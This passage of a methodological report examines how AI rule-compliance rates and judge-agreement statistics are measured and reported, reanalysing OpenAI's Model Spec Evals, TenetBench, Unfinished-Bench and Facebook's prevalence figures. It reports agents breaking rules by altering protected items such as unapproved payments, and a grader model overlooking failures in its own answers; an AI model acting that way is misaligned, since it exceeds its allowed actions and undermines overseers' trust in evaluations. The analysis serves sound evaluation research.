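4. Which agreement statistic does the report give, and does it describe the same label as the headline?
5. What was the flag rate among the double-labelled outputs?
6. How did the evaluator turn several labels into one?
7. Do the double-labelled outputs represent the ones behind the headline?

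Few reports answer all seven, but a reader can sometimes calculate a missing answer from the figures that are there.

### OpenAI's Model Spec Evals

In March 2026 OpenAI published compliance rates for six of its models on 596 prompts covering the text-only parts of its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 82% for GPT-5 Instant, 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant, 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking.

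Each prompt tests one of 225 focus areas and has its own short rubric for compliance. In one example, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, the user asks for three, and the rubric accepts only one. Most prompts are simple everyday requests, unlike those in the stress test of the Model Spec. The spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models, and Guo and Wolfe expect this to explain some of the improvement.

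GPT-5 Thinking graded every response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7. Taking the median removes much of the grader's random variation, but five grades from one model are not equivalent to labels from five raters. A response with a median of 5 counts as a violation, and the post does not give the number of such responses, so a reader can't tell how much a lower cut-off would raise the compliance rates.

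The post contains no agreement figure, although people did check the rubrics. For each prompt, the team wrote hypothetical responses, people labelled them compliant or noncompliant, and the grader then scored them with the rubric. If the grader's verdict differed from the human label, the team checked whether the rubric, the grader's reading of it, or the label was wrong.

This is a good way to find faulty rubrics, and publishing how often the verdicts initially differed would have been useful. But even that figure would not be the grader's error rate on real outputs. People who write a response to illustrate a violation will usually write a clear one, whereas models also produce answers that partly comply. And if the team corrects every mismatch it finds, agreement on the hypothetical responses will be high regardless of how accurately the grader judges real outputs.

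The sampling error on the 87% rate is about ±2.7 points if the prompts are independent. The real margin is probably a little wider, because each focus area has two or three prompts and a model that fails one may well fail the others.

Without an agreement figure, a reader can still work out how much agreement a claim would need. Suppose somebody cites the 87% to show that GPT-5.4 Thinking breaks the spec on fewer than 20% of these prompts. With independent errors, the highest possible true rate is p/(p + κ(1 − p)). Setting this equal to a threshold T and solving for κ gives

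κ needed = [p/(1 − p)] / [T/(1 − T)].

For p = 13% and T = 20%, the κ needed is 0.149/0.25 = 0.60, and it rises to 0.85 for a claim of fewer than 15%. The three judges in the stress test had a κ of 0.42, but they worked without rubrics and on harder prompts. A κ of 0.60 is plausible for Model Spec Evals, but a reader would need evidence to assume 0.85.

Guo and Wolfe warn that the absolute scores "should not be taken too seriously", because they do not weight prompts by importance or by frequency in real use. They recommend comparing models within each section of the spec, which avoids the weighting problem but increases sampling error. If a section has 100 prompts, the 17-point gap between a model at 72% and one at 89% has a margin of error of about ±11 points, assuming the two sets of responses are independent. Guo and Wolfe report gaps of at least 10 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking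 in almost every section, and that consistency is more convincing than any single gap.

Comparisons also depend on the grader making similar errors on each model. Grader error alone could explain the whole 17-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking only if the error rates differed extremely, such as if the grader wrongly flagged 19% of GPT-4o's compliant responses and none of GPT-5 Thinking's. That is unlikely because the grader has a rubric for every prompt.

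The order of the best two models is much less certain. GPT-5 Thinking leads GPT-5.4 Thinking by 2 points, and the sampling margin for two independent samples is ±3.7 points. The lead would also appear if the grader missed 15% of GPT-5 Thinking's violations and none of GPT-5.4 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking is the grader, and Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 was much more likely to overlook failures in its own answers than in those of unrelated models.

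### OpenAI's report on sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes an agreement figure, but readers can easily apply it to the wrong percentage. The report describes an update to ChatGPT's default model for conversations with people in distress. OpenAI automatically scored more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. It also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the new model's responses with those of earlier models.

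| Area | Automated compliance, previous GPT-5 | Automated compliance, new GPT-5 | Clinicians: fall in undesired responses since GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% |

It is not entirely clear what the automated rates count. The report describes them as compliance with desired behaviour. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, gives the new model 0.926 for mental health and 0.976 for emotional reliance, and the previous model 0.273 and 0.507. The report's rates appear to be these same measurements with the last digit cut off. But the addendum defines its scores as the share of responses that contain nothing OpenAI's policy disallows. A cold or unhelpful reply can be permitted and still be undesirable, so the two definitions could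 give quite different rates.

Both documents say that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. According to the addendum, OpenAI built the evaluations around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal responses. This choice lowers the previous model's score, so it may explain some of the rise from 27% to 92%.

The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. That range can't be the reliability of the 92%, because a 92% rate leaves only 8% of labels "undesired", and this much disagreement requires more. Whenever two clinicians disagree, exactly one of their two labels is "undesired". If they disagree on 23% of responses, at least 11.5% of all their labels must be "undesired", even if they never both object to the same response. At 71% agreement, the minimum is 14.5%.

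The automated grader flagged 3% to 9% of the new model's responses. Two raters who flag at those average rates can disagree on at most 6% to 18% of outputs, so they must agree on at least 82%. The clinicians' agreement was therefore measured on a set with many more undesired responses, as one would expect if the set includes answers from GPT-4o.

The report does not give the flag rate for that set, and without it the agreement could be poor or moderate:

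| Share of responses labelled undesired | κ at 71% agreement | κ at 77% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |

OpenAI calls the clinicians' reliability "fair". If "fair" refers to Landis and Koch's band of 0.21 to 0.40, the clinicians labelled between 18% and 41% of responses as undesired (or between 59% and 82%, since the formula is symmetrical). This is an inference from one word, and OpenAI could have made it unnecessary by publishing the actual percentage.

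A comparison of the automated grader with the clinicians on the same responses would help most in interpreting the 92% figure, but the report doesn't provide one. The clinicians' results still support the claim that the new model is better, provided that the clinicians made similar errors on both models' responses.

### TenetBench and its adjudicated labels

Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) publish much more about their judge in *TenetBench*. They tested 14 combinations of model and reasoning mode on requests that conflict with Russian professional codes, such as those for notaries and psychologists. A language model judged whether each answer conflicted with the relevant clause, and found that 67% did. Each request also had a harmless counterpart, and the judge found violations in 17% of the answers to those.

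The team fixed the judge's model and prompt before collecting any human labels on these answers, so nobody could tune the judge to match them. Three specialists then labelled 1,860 answers, and an adjudicator settled the cases they left unresolved. For the violation label, agreement between the judge and the adjudicated label had a κ of 0.84 on the conflicting requests and 0.66 on the harmless ones, with an AC1 of 0.92 on both.

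For the harmless requests, a reader can reconstruct the four counts. People flagged 13.6% of 660 answers and the judge flagged 12.3%, which makes 90 and 81. A test of whether these rates differ gave p = 0.243, which fits 47 disputed answers:

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| People flag | 62 | 28 |
| People do not flag | 19 | 551 |

Compared with human raters, the judge has a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 97%. Its overall violation rate is close to the human raters' only because its 28 misses and 19 false alarms mostly cancel out. For individual models, the judge reported violation rates on harmless requests from 10.0% to 20.8%. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with these error rates would widen that range to between 10% and 27%. This is only a rough guide, because most of the validated answers came from different harmless requests than those used for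 the models' rates.

The human rate also depends on how the evaluator combines the labels. It is 13.6% with the adjudicator's decisions, 18.9% if a majority of the three specialists decides and the adjudicator only breaks ties, and 21.3% if every label counts separately. Adjudication therefore removed at least 35 violations that a majority vote would have counted. The judge matches the adjudicated rate well, but it is far too lenient for an evaluator who wants the average flag rate of 21.3%.

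Pairs of specialists agreed with each other less (AC1 from 0.73 to 0.84) than the judge agreed with the adjudicated label. Anichkov and colleagues expected this, since adjudication removes some individual mistakes. They also state that agreement does not show that either side is right.

The judge and the specialists may share errors, because both saw two notes describing how the request put pressure on the clause. When the team removed the notes from the judge's prompt, the judge flagged 6 percentage points fewer answers, and its AC1 with people fell from 0.915 to 0.872. The notes may help raters spot real violations, or they may lead both people and the judge to find violations where there are none. Comparing the judge with the human labels can't show which explanation is right, because people had read the notes too.

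Another check did not need human labels. The team took 300 answers that the judge had called violations, replaced the clause with one from another profession's code, and ran the judge again. It no longer found a violation in 91% of them, which is good evidence that its verdicts depend on the rule and not just on suspicious text.

The violation rates on conflicting requests ranged from 15% for the best model to 88% for the worst. Errors of the size found here could not plausibly reverse the order of those two models, but they could reorder models whose rates are a few points apart.

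### Agreement about a different label

A high κ in a paper may have nothing to do with its violation rate. The κ of 0.84 in *Unfinished-Bench* comes from the 21 transcripts that its judge labelled twice, and concerns only the reasons agents gave for their decisions. Each task contains an item that the agent must leave alone, such as a payment that lacks an approval, and code determines violations by checking the logs and the server for changes to that item.

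Using ordinary code to count violations avoids rater disagreement, but readers should still ask what the code counts as a violation. In a sample of 178 violations, 37 happened when the agent ran a command as a test or by mistake. These count because the protected item changed, but a reader interested in deliberate rule-breaking would exclude at least some of them.

An agent can also avoid violations by doing nothing. When the rule was in an internal document and the agents had no instruction to persist, gpt-oss-120b broke it in 64.9% of runs and gpt-oss-20b in 59.8%. However, gpt-oss-20b used no work tool in 19.1% of its runs, compared with 5.7% for gpt-oss-120b. If none of those runs contained a violation, excluding them raises the rates to 69% for gpt-oss-120b and 74% for gpt-oss-20b. That difference is within sampling error, but the smaller model no longer looks safer.

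Agreement figures can also cover more than two labels. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow norms of research integrity, reports that its two judges agreed on 96.3% of responses, with a κ of 0.942. These numbers imply a chance agreement of 36%. Two raters who agree this often on a yes-or-no label would match by chance at least about half the time, so the judges must have had three or more labels to choose from. Their κ therefore cannot be used directly in the formulas for a yes-or-no violation rate.

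Human raters labelled 997 of the responses in *SciIntBench*, about 200 for each of five ways of framing the request, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.878. Agreement was lowest on the "covert" framing. Pooling different kinds of request can produce a high κ if raters easily tell the obvious cases apart, even when they struggle within one group, so a reader who cares about covert requests needs the agreement figure for those requests. By contrast, Anichkov and colleagues note that the study's harmless requests had a κ of 0.000 despite 93.8% agreement, which probably reflects the rarity of one label more than the raters' performance.

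If a report gives both percent agreement and κ for a yes-or-no label, the flag rate in the double-labelled sample follows, provided both raters flag at similar rates:

2p(1 − p) = (1 − percent agreement)/(1 − κ)

In *EUDAIMONIA*, people agreed with each other on 88.9% of their comparisons, with a κ of 0.76. Dividing the disagreement rate by 1 − κ gives 0.111/0.24 = 0.46, so they flagged about 36% or 64% of the responses. That κ doesn't carry over directly to a model that violates the rules 5% of the time, because the flag rates differ.

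According to Anichkov and colleagues, PsychEthicsBench, a test based on professional ethics in psychology, does not report how well its judge agrees with human labels. They also say that *CompliBench* avoids κ altogether. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluated generated text between 2020 and 2025, records agreement among people separately from comparisons between people and language-model judges. Readers should also keep the two apart, because the clinicians in OpenAI's report supplied only a measure of agreement among people.

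### What Facebook publishes about violations

Social networks faced the same reporting problem before AI developers did. Facebook's *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019) estimated that 11 to 14 of every 10,000 content views showed adult nudity or sexual activity that broke the company's rules. This figure, which Facebook calls prevalence, counts views, so a post has more weight when more people see it. Model Spec Evals instead gives every prompt the same weight, however common that kind of request is.

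Meta, Facebook's parent company, says that reviewers label samples of views and that the published range is a 95% interval for sampling error. It also says that because reviewers make mistakes, two people may review a sample, with a third breaking ties, but it does not report how often the first two disagree.

When violations are this rare, even tiny error rates matter. If a single reviewer wrongly flagged one compliant view in 1,000, false alarms would contribute about 10 per 10,000, or most of the reported 11 to 14. If three such reviewers made independent errors and the majority decided, false alarms would contribute only 0.03 per 10,000. Double review is very effective against slips, but not against misreadings that reviewers share. OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania has a similar problem, since a false-positive rate of 0.01% would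 double a true rate of that size.

Facebook had outside experts review its figures in 2019. Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale chaired the group. Its members were paid but were not Facebook employees, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2019). Plumb (2019) gives Facebook's summary of the findings in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*. The group considered prevalence a reasonable measure and found Facebook's audit of its reviewers' accuracy well designed, "if executed as described".

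That condition matters because the experts had no access to user data and did not audit the data behind the metrics. Their first recommendation was to publish accuracy rates. In a longer reply, *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts*, Plumb (2019) objects that reasonable people disagree about some content, which makes it hard to say whether a label is accurate.

This is a fair objection to a single accuracy rate, but also a good reason to publish how often reviewers disagree. Percent agreement doesn't require a correct answer, and Facebook could calculate it wherever two people had labelled the same content. The group also suggested checking reviewers' judgments against users' interpretations of the rules. Plumb replied that users often do not know or understand the rules. That reply makes sense if prevalence is meant to estimate π, but it is less persuasive if prevalence is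 meant to show how often users encounter content they consider unacceptable.

In an assessment included in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the accounting firm EY found the company's enforcement metrics for the last quarter of 2021 "fairly stated, in all material respects", based on specified criteria. Such an opinion can reassure readers that a company calculated a rate the way it said it did, but it doesn't show how the rate would change with other reviewers or another reading of the rules.

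### Whether imperfect rates are worth publishing

In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Chan doubts that readers can do much with adherence figures. He thinks neither a rate of 95% nor a difference between 95% and 98% is necessarily meaningful. A low score may show only that a behaviour is hard to train, and two developers' evaluations may not be comparable even if they use the same name for the behaviour.

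Whether 95% differs meaningfully from 98% depends mostly on how the evaluator obtained the two numbers. If one judge grades two models on the same 1,000 prompts, the sampling margin for the difference is at most about ±1.6 points when the models' failures tend to coincide or are unrelated. Judge error could still create the gap, and the evaluator can test for this with reference labels for each model. If two developers each use their own rule, prompts and judge, readers can conclude almost nothing from a 3-point gap. In the stress test, changing only the judge moved the rate by up to 13 points.

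Chan nevertheless wants developers to publish adherence results regularly, before and after release, and to explain how they measured them. Without such evidence, people may trust a model that ignores its published rules, or avoid one that follows them. A developer could also respond to public criticism by rewriting the rules without changing the model. He also wants developers to describe serious violations, which is useful even when the overall rate is uncertain.

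Publishing compliance rates could make the rules worse. Chan notes that developers under pressure to show high adherence might write vaguer rules or leave out the behaviours that are hardest to achieve. Publishing agreement figures could add to this pressure, because a narrower rule can also raise agreement, as Cisco's harassment definition did. This is another reason to state the rule's version beside the rate.

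On balance, the case for publishing an imperfect rate is stronger, because readers can use it if the report also gives the method and the counts. Model Spec Evals has no agreement figure, but it describes the grader, the cut-off and the prompts in enough detail to show that readers can be more confident in the gap between its oldest and best models than in the order of the best two.

### A reporting template

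The necessary information fits in a short table. The one here uses raters A and B from the running example, with invented details for the rule and the prompts. An evaluator who has nothing to report for an entry should write "none", so readers know which errors nobody has measured.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | No step-by-step weapon instructions, version 1; yes-or-no labels |
| Outputs | 1,000, one for each prompt |
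| Raters | A and B, working separately with the same instructions |
| Double-labelled outputs | All 1,000, the same outputs as in the headline rate |
| Headline violation rate | 5.0%, from A's labels alone; sampling margin ±1.4 points |
| Flag rates | A 5.0%, B 5.0% |
| Four counts | Both flag 31, only A 19, only B 19, neither 931 |
| Agreement | κ = 0.60 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.72); agreement on violations 0.62 |
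| Other voting rules | 6.9% if either flag is enough, 3.1% if both must flag |
| Reference labels | None |
| Range for the true rate | 3.1% to 8.1% if errors are independent, before sampling error; no limit if raters may share errors freely |
| Claims about the true rate | Supports "below 15%" if errors are independent; does not support "below 6%" |
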